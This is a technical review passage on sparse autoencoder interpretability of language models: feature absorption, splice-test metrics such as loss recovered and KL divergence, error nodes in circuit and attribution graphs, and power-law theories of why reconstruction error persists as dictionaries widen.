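In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, so the general latent stops firing where the specific one does. This makes the general feature look rarer than it is. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show this for text beginning with the letter "a", using dictionaries for embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. In a dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on 88% to 100% of the texts in each of four groups,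 those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on all the "ah" texts but on only 24% of the "ab" texts, 34% of the "ap" texts and 39% of the "as" texts. New latents for those three groups had taken over the texts it no longer fired on.

The general latent recovered at much larger widths. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so a tight limit on active latents may be the main cause of the dip. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data does not consistently reduce absorption.

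Peng and colleagues interpret their results with a theory in which the model has a fixed set of basic features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They prove that a good dictionary of width $m$ recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$-th most common. If frequency falls as rank to the power $-a$, with $a > 1$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered is at least proportional to $m^{1-1/a}$. For $a = 1.2$, at the steep end of the measured range, that is only $m^{1/6}$, or about 7 for a dictionary with 131,072 latents. Their simulations recovered a much larger fraction than the theorem guarantees. The theory also assumes that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of features, which is doubtful for language models given the measurements of reconstruction error.

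Their experiments support the general idea for common features. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a close match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 latents, and more common features were more likely to persist. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. In most cases, principal components from the same datasets shared almost no directions.

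An early post, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, reported a similar division. Some latents had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary, others had no close match, and few fell in between. Latent frequencies are therefore most reliable for common features, whose latents recur across dictionaries. A rare latent's frequency may depend on the training run that produced it.

Groups of latents may be more stable across training runs than single latents. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and others (2026) found that latents that change with the random starting point contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur from run to run. Different runs may therefore divide the same few dimensions in different ways. If so, researchers could compare how often anything in such a subspace is active, even if the frequencies of its individual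 latents mean little.

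## What happens to the model's predictions when the reconstruction is put back in

Running a language model on the reconstruction instead of the original activation directly tests how much the model depends on what the dictionary misses. With a 16-million-latent dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. In GPT-2, reconstruction errors change the predictions two to four times as much as random noise of the same size.

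### The splice test

Researchers run the model twice on the same text. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace each token's activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, then let the remaining layers run as usual. The splice loss gap is the second run's next-token loss minus the first's.

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over tokens. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the geometric mean of that probability falls to $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$ times its earlier value.

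A gap of 0.3 is hard to judge on its own, so most papers compare it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether. The result is called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}} .$$

A score of 1 means that the splice did no harm, and 0 means that the reconstruction was no better than the deleted activation. Researchers delete an activation in one of two ways. Zero ablation sets every entry to zero, and mean ablation replaces the activation with the average activation over a dataset. Suppose zero ablation raises the loss in the example to 12.0 and mean ablation raises it to 7.0. The same gap of 0.3 then gives two scores:

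$$\text{zero: } \frac{12.0 - 2.3}{12.0 - 2.0} = 97\%, \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{7.0 - 2.3}{7.0 - 2.0} = 94\% .$$

Zero ablation gives higher scores than mean ablation because an all-zero vector is unlike anything the later layers received in training. The zero-ablated model in the example does worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 10.8. Mean ablation gives the later layers a typical vector, but a poor reconstruction can still score well against it. A splice that raised the loss from 2.0 to 4.0 would cut the typical probability of the correct token from about 14% to about 2%, yet it would score 80% against zero ablation and 60% against mean ablation.

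### A tenth of GPT-4's training compute

Gao and colleagues put reconstructions from their largest dictionary back into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against zero ablation. They give this number little weight because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a very poor explanation of its behaviour can score well.

Gao et al. (2024) preferred to measure the spliced model's loss by the pretraining compute a language model would need to match it, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

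The two figures describe the same gap but look very different because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If ten times as much compute lowers a model's loss from 2.3 to 2.0, the splice in the example cancels that entire improvement, even though it scores 97% or 94% on the recovery scale. Most of that scale covers models far worse than anything people use, and the differences between successive generations of models fit into its last few percent. The compute figure measures the gap against those differences, the ones that matter to researchers studying an advanced model.

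Expressing the loss as equivalent training compute has its own weakness, because two models with equal loss need not make the same mistakes. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute probably does somewhat worse on many kinds of text, whereas GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in may do nearly as well as the original on most text and much worse where the dictionary lacks a relevant latent. The one-tenth figure also comes from replacing activations at a single layer, using one dictionary from 2024.

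Gao and colleagues also tested how well reconstruction error predicts the increase in the model's loss. When they fixed the number of active latents and varied only the dictionary's width, the increase followed a clean power law in the squared error. In GPT-2 small, however, TopK dictionaries raised the loss less than other types with the same squared error, and the power law also failed when they changed the number of active latents after training.

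### Splice results for newer dictionaries

More recent results use mean ablation and smaller models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents, 128 of them active, on four open models with one to two billion parameters. They spliced in the reconstructions about 85% of the way through each network and also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and spliced predictions, which is zero when the two are identical.

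| Model | Variance unexplained | Loss recovered (mean ablation) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.2% | 97.4% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3% | 93.7% | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 18.8% | 97.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 13.2% | 97.0% | 0.25 |

These models have no massive activations at the chosen layers, so a dominant direction does not distort the first column. Unexplained variance is still a poor indicator of how much the model's predictions worsen. The dictionaries for Llama and OLMo leave almost the same share of variance unexplained, but the share of recoverable loss that the reconstruction fails to recover is more than twice as large for Llama. Gemma has the best reconstruction but only the third-best recovery score.

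The KL divergence can reflect changes in the predictions that leave the loss unchanged. Suppose the correct next word is "Paris", and the original model gives 50% to "Paris", 40% to "Lyon" and 10% to "Rome". If the spliced model gives 50% to "Paris", 10% to "Lyon" and 40% to "Rome", the loss on this token is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42. In their main experiment, Ognev and colleagues built a single dictionary to serve all four models. For Qwen3, this raised the unexplained variance from 16.2% to 19.6% and lowered the recovered loss by only 1.6 percentage points, but it raised the KL divergence from 0.19 to 0.31.

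A reconstruction that leaves more variance unexplained can still preserve the model's predictions better. Ognev and colleagues tested two older designs for sharing one dictionary among models, a crosscoder and a universal sparse autoencoder. On Qwen3, the crosscoder left 32% of the variance unexplained and the universal autoencoder 24%, but the crosscoder recovered more of the loss (94.2% against 92.5%) and had the lower KL divergence. The same reversal occurred on Llama.

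*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports a related mismatch in the middle layers of language models. With the number of active latents fixed, the share of variance explained could rise with scale while the spliced predictions got worse. According to the log, the share rose because the variance of the activations, its denominator, changed, and the spliced loss should be the main test of a dictionary. The bypass method described earlier, however, improved both the reconstruction and the spliced predictions.

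Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. The 98.2% for GPT-4 was measured with zero ablation and the 93.7% to 97.4% in the table with mean ablation, so the higher score does not mean the GPT-4 dictionary was better. Ognev and colleagues also trained on 3.9 million token positions, compared with 40 billion tokens for the GPT-4 dictionary.

### Whether the errors do unusual damage

The splice loss gap does not show whether reconstruction errors do more damage than other changes of the same size. In March 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, using residual-stream dictionaries and two million tokens. Gurnee compared replacing each activation with its reconstruction to replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. At every layer, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than the random points did, with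 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence.

Gurnee found that shrinkage did not explain the excess KL divergence. Errors building up across a text did not explain it either, because replacing the activation of just one token still produced more than twice the KL divergence of random noise. The excess varied a good deal between tokens, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as random points and others doing far more.

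The weak point in Gurnee's comparison was the random noise, which was isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the later layers respond mainly to 200 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, isotropic noise puts only about 26% of its squared length into those dimensions. An error shaped like the activations might put 80% there, and would then damage the predictions roughly three times as much without being unusual in any other way.

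Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, showed that the direction of a perturbation matters, although they did not test dictionary errors. They changed GPT-2 small's activations in various directions and measured how much the predictions changed. Isotropic directions had much less effect than directions drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

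Their improved baseline also had a flaw. It moved each activation $x$ towards another vector $t$, giving $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$ after a step of size $\alpha$. A step with $\alpha = 1/4$ therefore weakens every feature on the token by a quarter, as well as adding a quarter of $t$, whereas an error vector need not weaken the existing features.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed the flaw by using the difference between two unrelated vectors, $x_1 - x_2$, neither of which is the activation under test. In one version, the two vectors are real activations from other texts. In the other, they come from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations. If activations are sums of features, then

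$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\right] d_i ,$$

so the noise in the first version is itself a combination of the model's features, which makes it a more realistic comparison.

They repeated Gurnee's experiment with these baselines and several dictionaries. The reconstructions again did much more damage than isotropic noise, but the difference from the new baselines was generally much smaller. At layer 6 the difference nearly vanished, whether the dictionaries had few active latents or many, but it varied considerably at other layers. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the excess had disappeared, which somewhat overstates this evidence. Heimersheim also became less confident in the earlier work, and a note added to that report in September 2024 attributes much of its result on sensitive directions to the flawed baseline.

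Both sides of the dispute agree that the reconstruction error lies largely in directions that affect the model's predictions, since splicing in the reconstruction does more harm than isotropic noise in every comparison. Lee and Heimersheim's result shows that the error has about the effect one would expect from a realistic change of the same size. This does not show that the error consists of features, because the normally distributed baseline, which matches only the mean and covariance of real activations, did about as much damage as differences between real activations.

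### Plateaus around real activations

Some changes to an activation barely affect a model's predictions. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a real GPT-2 activation in a random direction, and in one example the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from a random vector with the same covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change at once. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, a post from October 2025, describes similar plateaus between pairs of inputs. As an activation moves from one input's value to another's, the output often stays nearly constant for most of the way and then shifts suddenly.

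One possible reason is that features stored in superposition constantly interfere with each other, so the network may learn to suppress small changes spread over many features. If so, an error made of many tiny inaccuracies would disrupt the model less than an error vector of the same length that removes one feature entirely, even though both add equally to FVU.

Real activations tend to sit on plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the model's output, but the dictionary's reconstructions may not. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding up latents. When the latents were chosen to match the statistics and geometry of real activations, the artificial activations behaved more like real ones but still had no plateaus. The experiment did not use reconstructions of particular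 activations, so it only suggests that a model running on reconstructions may respond differently to further changes.

An ordinary dictionary learns to match the activations, while an end-to-end dictionary learns to preserve the model's final predictions, so its errors can be large without changing those predictions much. Lee and Heimersheim extended the error vectors of both kinds to various lengths at layer 6 of GPT-2. The effect of the ordinary dictionaries' errors grew much like that of the covariance-matched noise. The end-to-end errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, beyond which the KL divergence rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82.

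### Adding back part of the error

Engels and colleagues' split of the error into a part that a linear function of the activation predicts, $B^*x$, and a nonlinear remainder gives a more detailed version of the splice test. Engels and colleagues added only one part back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the splice loss gap closed:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{L(\hat{x}) - L(\hat{x} + \text{part})}{L(\hat{x}) - L(x)} .$$

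They did this for dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, either with 16,000 latents or with about 60 active per token. They predicted each part's recovery in two ways, from its length and from the share of the missing variance it restores, and both predictions were fairly accurate. For example, if the two parts were equally large and the gap was 0.3, restoring either one would close the gap by about 0.15. The linear part may have recovered slightly more than expected from its size.

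This is evidence that the linear error is not mostly noise that the model ignores. If it were, restoring it should have closed much less of the gap than the error's size predicts.

The result for the nonlinear part is harder to interpret. If that part consists of the dictionary's own mistakes, putting it back removes them, which improves the predictions whether or not the model represented anything in those directions. For example, if a reconstruction wrongly adds a trace of "French text" to an English sentence, the predictions get worse, and cancelling the trace repairs them even though no feature was missing. The splice test measures the harm to the predictions but does not show whether it came from a lost feature or an introduced mistake.

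### Error terms in feature circuits

Researchers also use dictionaries to trace how a model reaches a particular answer. They draw a circuit, a graph whose nodes are active latents and whose edges show how much one latent affects another. The graph must also include whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, usually as one error node per layer and token. An error node can influence later nodes, but researchers can't interpret it.

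In their work on sparse feature circuits, Marks and others measure a node's importance by replacing its value with the one from a contrasting prompt and observing the effect. The blog post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* applies this method to Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb. It measures success by faithfulness, which works like loss recovered. Faithfulness is 1 if the model with parts removed prefers the correct verb as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than a model with every node set to its average.

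Faithfulness fell to 0.13 when the residual-stream error nodes on the last word were set to their averages in all but the last two layers. The graph therefore depended almost entirely on nodes that nobody could interpret. Removing the error nodes for the attention and feed-forward blocks lowered faithfulness much less.

The authors then left the error nodes out and restored about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 to their normal values. Faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the error nodes' influence therefore seems to pass through a few later latents, including one for plural subjects, that the model computes partly from what earlier dictionaries missed. They suspect that some features build up gradually over several layers, and that a dictionary for a single layer does not capture the unfinished versions. They also consider the simpler explanation that the earlier dictionaries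 lack some features.

Replacing the error nodes with their values from the contrasting prompt pushed the model towards the other verb form. Noise unrelated to the sentence would not do that consistently, so these errors carry some information about the prompt. This counts against a third explanation, proposed by a commenter, that the errors might carry no information and that restoring them might only keep later layers from receiving unfamiliar input.

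The post describes its results as preliminary, and it covers one grammatical task. Its average scores can also hide large differences between prompts. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.83 over all the prompts but only 0.53 over the third on which the full model was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

### Error terms in attribution graphs

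Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*. These are dictionaries that predict the output of a model's feed-forward blocks from the residual stream. Each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every feed-forward block at once disrupts the model much more than replacing one activation, because each layer's errors change the input to the next.

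The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With all the blocks replaced, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out easy tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%.

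To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amount back at every layer and token as an error node, which makes the model's output exact again. They then compute how much of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes. They take the absolute weights of the edges into each node, scale them to sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, so the total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is

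$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

Two scores summarise the result. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces all the way back to the words of the prompt without starting at an error node. For one example prompt, they report:

| Dictionary (10 million latents) | Completeness | Replacement score |
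|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With the better method, error nodes supply about 20% of the direct input to important nodes and are the source of about 39% of the influence on the answer. With separate transcoders, their share of the direct input is almost the same, but they are the source of 63% of the influence.

The replacement scores are lower than the completeness scores because the error enters at every step. If 80% of each node's input comes from other explained nodes, a path of two steps has 64% of its influence explained, and a path of four steps has 41%. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising the two completeness scores to those powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table. The match is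 only suggestive because the prompts differ, but it illustrates why a modest error at each layer can leave much of a long computation unexplained.

People then prune the graphs to make them readable, which adds to the unexplained share because the completeness score counts everything removed as error. On another prompt, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave 0.70.

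### What an average loss can hide

A splice test on ordinary text can barely detect the loss of any single rare feature. Suppose a feature matters on one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, which effectively means the model no longer predicts the correct answer. The average loss rises by only 0.000005. Even a thousand such features would add only 0.005, far less than the gap of 0.3 in the earlier example. A dictionary could therefore remove a model's ability to handle many uncommon subjects with hardly any effect on its score.

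The remedy is to test on text where the behaviour of interest occurs, as Muhamed and colleagues did with physics papers. Engels and colleagues also mention that Anders and Bloom ran language benchmarks with the reconstruction in place. Such tests can find failures only in areas someone has thought to check.

Even when the gap is small, the model may not be working in the same way. Other parts of a network sometimes make up for a missing one, so the predictions can stay similar without a feature that the model normally uses. End-to-end dictionaries may preserve the final predictions by sending information along a different route through the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues found signs of a similar problem when they compared the effects of changing activations in the original model and in the version they use for their graphs. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later,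 but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a failure that an average would hide. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. They note that the prompt is unlike typical text, on which the transcoder is more accurate.

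## Whether a power-law tail of features makes the error irreducible

A long tail of rare features does not by itself make the reconstruction error irreducible. If feature frequencies follow a power law and a dictionary learns the most common features first, the error keeps falling towards zero as the dictionary widens. It may fall so slowly that no dictionary of practical size gets close to zero, but this depends on an exponent that nobody has measured for a language model's own features. A limit on the number of active latents comes much closer to producing an error that stays constant as the dictionary widens.

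### One latent per feature

The simplest case assumes that every feature is either absent or present at strength 1, that all feature directions are perpendicular, and that one latent represents one feature perfectly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath begin with it in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Suppose the feature of rank $i$ is present on a share of tokens

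$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha > 0 ,$$

so that $\alpha$ is the amount by which the frequency exponent exceeds 1. Missing a rare feature adds about $p_i$ to the mean squared error. The best use of $N$ latents is therefore to cover the $N$ most common features, which leaves

$$E(N) \propto \sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_N^\infty x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dx = \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha} .$$

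Dividing by the sum over all features, $\zeta(1+\alpha) = \sum_{i \ge 1} i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, gives the share of feature occurrences that the dictionary misses:

$$U(N) \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)} .$$

This share falls with every added latent and tends to zero. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, and the formula contains no constant term. How fast it falls depends heavily on $\alpha$:

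| $\alpha$ | Missed at $10^4$ latents | At $10^6$ | At $10^8$ | At $10^{10}$ | Extra width needed to halve the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.008% | 0.0008% | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 14% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 38% | 24% | 15% | 9% | about 1,000 times |

The missed share of occurrences equals the missed share of variance only if all features are equally strong. If squared strength also falls with rank, as $i^{-c}$, the error falls faster, as $N^{-(\alpha+c)}$. If rare features are stronger than common ones, it falls more slowly. For latents in Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, mean squared activation, which combines frequency and strength, fell with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27. Replacing $\alpha$ with 0.03 and 0.27 gives missed shares of 65% and 2% at a million latents. The measurements are therefore compatible with a tail that causes most of the error or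 very little of it.

### When "irreducible in practice" is fair

With $\alpha = 0.1$, getting from 24% to 12% takes about a billion latents. Doubling the width of a GPT-4 dictionary roughly triples the compute, so ten doublings would multiply it by tens of thousands. It is fair to call such an error irreducible in practice for a given training method and compute budget. With $\alpha = 0.5$ that description would be wrong, because a million latents would already cover more than 99.9% of feature occurrences. The tail could not then account for the 28% to 36% of variance that dictionaries of that size leave unexplained in GPT-4.

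Gao and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to GPT-4's error. A power-law tail of features can explain the power law but not the constant. The fitted exponents, 0.16 for 32 active latents and 0.22 for 128, are plausible values of $\alpha$. The tail could also flatten the curve only if feature frequencies fell more slowly at high ranks than at low ones.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 10% of all feature occurrences belong to a trillion equally rare features. A dictionary that devotes 100 million latents to them covers one in 10,000, so the share it misses stays close to 10% at any width that anyone could train. The "memorization features" that Olah and Jermyn speculated about, each tied to one passage, could produce a tail like this. It would be much flatter than a Zipfian one, and nobody has measured whether it exists.

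### Exponents at or below 1

The sum over all features is finite only if the frequency exponent, $s = 1 + \alpha$, is greater than 1. If it is 1 or less, the number of features must itself be finite. Call this number $M$. The missed share is then approximately

$$U(N) \approx \frac{\ln(M/N)}{\ln M} \;\; (s = 1), \qquad U(N) \approx 1 - \left(\frac{N}{M}\right)^{1-s} \;\; (s < 1) .$$

If a model has a billion features and a power-law exponent of 1, a dictionary with a million latents misses 33% of feature occurrences, one with 10 million misses 22%, and one with 100 million misses 11%. Every tenfold increase removes the same 11 percentage points, until the error reaches zero at a billion latents. With an exponent of 0.74, a million latents miss 83% and 100 million still miss 45%. On logarithmic axes, these curves get steeper as the number of latents $N$ approaches the number of features $M$,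 rather than levelling off at a floor.

Exponents below 1 are plausible. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured how quickly firing frequency falls with rank in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the exponent was 0.74 for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and 0.57 for one with 32,000. They conclude that $\alpha$ might be about 0.5 to 0.7, but this seems to be a mistake. The measured exponent is $1 + \alpha$ in their formula, so $\alpha$ would be between $-0.43$ and $-0.26$. Other Gemma dictionaries gave exponents of 1.00 to 1.20, and latents are not the same as features, so the exponent for features could be above or below 1.

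The same three cases appear in a much simpler system that can be solved exactly. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. It has to represent a vocabulary of $V$ words, whose frequencies follow a power law, in $N$ random dimensions. When the exponent $s$ is above 1, the error falls as $N^{-(s-1)}$. When $s$ is 1, the error is proportional to $\ln(V/N)/\ln V$. When $s$ is below 1, the error hardly drops until $N$ is a sizeable fraction of $V$. These predictions closely matched experiments on WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, whose word frequencies both have an exponent of about 0.94. The model is only an analogy for a dictionary, because $N$ counts dimensions and not latents, but both have limited capacity to represent items that are not equally common.

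Their result for an exponent of 1 also suggests how a constant error could appear across a series of language models. If the vocabulary grows and the width grows only as $N = V^{\beta}$ with $\beta < 1$, the error stays proportional to $1 - \beta$. For example, if larger language models represent more features and researchers widen their dictionaries as the two-thirds power of the number of features, a million latents for a billion features and 100 million latents for a trillion features would both miss a third of the occurrences. A wider dictionary would still reduce the error for each model.

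### Where the argument comes from

The argument began as an explanation of why a language model's own loss falls as a power law when the model grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. They assume that networks learn quanta in order of usefulness and that the frequencies at which text calls on them follow a power law with exponent $1 + \alpha$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a loss of

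$$L_n \approx L_\infty + \frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha} ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss that a missing quantum adds on the tokens that need it. Replacing quanta with features and loss with squared error gives the formula for the missed share. The constant $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains on tokens whose quantum the network has already learned, so it has nothing to do with the tail.

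Michaud and colleagues also derived what happens when data is the bottleneck. If a network needs $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last quantum it learns from $T$ training examples satisfies $T p_n = \tau$, so

$$n \propto T^{1/(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L - L_\infty \propto T^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)} .$$

For a dictionary, this means halving the error takes 8 times as much text when $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 2,000 times as much when $\alpha = 0.1$.

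Their evidence from real language models is suggestive at best. Across six Pythia models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, which implies quantum frequencies with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, they grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well by which weights each token would change in training. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. The same procedure gave about 1.1 on an artificial task whose true exponent was 1.4.

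A larger worry is that quanta may not exist. The derivation assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum, but Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens fell gradually over several model sizes, so either many quanta contribute to each token or learning is smooth. Assuming one quantum per prediction matters less for dictionaries. An activation contains many features at once, but squared errors along perpendicular directions add up, so each feature contributes its own term.

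A power-law curve is also poor evidence for a power-law tail, because the tail implies the curve but not the reverse. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, proves that, under broad assumptions, word frequencies with an exponent above 1 lead to power-law scaling of a language model's loss. The formulas of the quantization model, with a value estimated from text, give exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Dębowski compares these with the 0.095 and 0.076 that Kaplan and others measured. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also points out that when the frequency exponent is exactly 1, the quantization model predicts that loss does not fall as a power of model size, contrary to what researchers observe.

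*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites work by Barkeshli and others in which networks showed power-law scaling on random walks over graphs, data with no explicit power-law structure. It also cites a finding that superposition alone can produce power-law scaling. So if a dictionary's error falls as $N^{-0.2}$, the cause may be a tail of rare features with $\alpha = 0.2$, or it may be something else.

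### Features that absorb more than one latent

The simple derivation gives each feature one latent, but a circular feature can use dozens, each responding to a short arc of the circle. An additional latent can then either cover a common feature more finely or cover a rare one for the first time.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) solves this allocation problem for neural networks in general. In Brill's model, natural data consists of clusters, and all inputs in a cluster require the same behaviour. Brill uses percolation theory, the mathematics of randomly connected clusters, to show that cluster sizes follow a power law with $\alpha = 1$. When the network devotes $n_k$ units of capacity to learning cluster $k$'s function, its error on that cluster falls as $n_k^{-c/d}$, where $d$ is the cluster's dimension and $c$ depends on the type of network.

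The best network uses each unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. It starts with the largest cluster and adds capacity to the next one only when that reduces the loss more than further refining the largest. If $c/d$ is well above $\alpha$, the network quickly finishes each cluster and moves to the next, and the total error falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If $c/d$ is well below $\alpha$, it keeps refining a few large clusters, and the error falls as $N^{-c/d}$.

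For high-dimensional data, Brill's theory gives $d = 4$, and $c = 4$ for networks built from ReLU units, so $c/d$ equals $\alpha$ and such networks are at the threshold. A network with a million units of capacity would then reach only about 90,000 clusters. Brill tested the theory by fitting a nearest-neighbour predictor to simulated clusters with 50 random seeds, and the results agreed with the predicted curves. But the predictor was built to follow the optimal allocation, so the experiment does not show that a trained network would find it.

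Michaud, Gorton and McGrath carried this model over to sparse autoencoders. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature, that its direction lies within that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Under these assumptions the training loss splits into one term per feature, and the only decision left is how many latents $n_i$ each feature gets. If the loss on one feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, the best choice is the rule given earlier, $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. It follows because one more latent must bring the same gain, $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, wherever it goes. With power-law frequencies the rule becomes

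$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of latents on the most common feature. The rarest feature in the dictionary has one latent, so the number of discovered features, $D(N)$, satisfies $\kappa\, D^{-\gamma} = 1$. What follows depends on whether $\beta$ is larger or smaller than $\alpha$.

If $\beta > \alpha$, then $\gamma < 1$ and the latents spread over many features. The dictionary finds a number of features proportional to its width, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as in the simple case. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the dictionary finds about 27 features for every 100 latents.

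If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma > 1$ and most latents pile up on the most common features. In that case

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}, \qquad \text{loss} \propto N^{-\beta} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with a million latents would capture only about 7,500 features, and about a third of the latents would go to the most common one. The loss would still tend to zero as the dictionary grows, but halving it would take about a million times as many latents, so the curve would look flat over any range that people can test.

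A single feature whose loss falls slowly can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath let the loss on the most common feature, a manifold, fall as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number $n$ of latents assigned to it, and made all the other features discrete, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. We can reproduce this figure by equating the gain from the manifold's last latent, $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, with the gain from the rarest of the $D$ discovered features, $D^{-1.5}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $n \approx 10^8$, this gives $D \approx 2.9$ million.

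Even then, by the same arithmetic, the rare features that the dictionary failed to discover would together account for only about 0.04% of the loss of an empty dictionary, while the one manifold would account for about 15%. Persistent error in this regime would come mostly from a common feature that the dictionary had already found thousands of times.

### Whether real dictionaries behave this way

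The per-feature exponent $\beta$ depends on the geometry of the feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents tiled it. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly. But a typical point activates two of them, with values that sum to about 1.27 on average, while a single latent pointing straight at it would have a value of only 1. Extra latents therefore reduce the sparsity penalty but need not change the unexplained variance nearly as much.

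Hollow spheres with more dimensions can absorb far more latents. For spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, the loss fell with $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents and showed no sign of levelling off.

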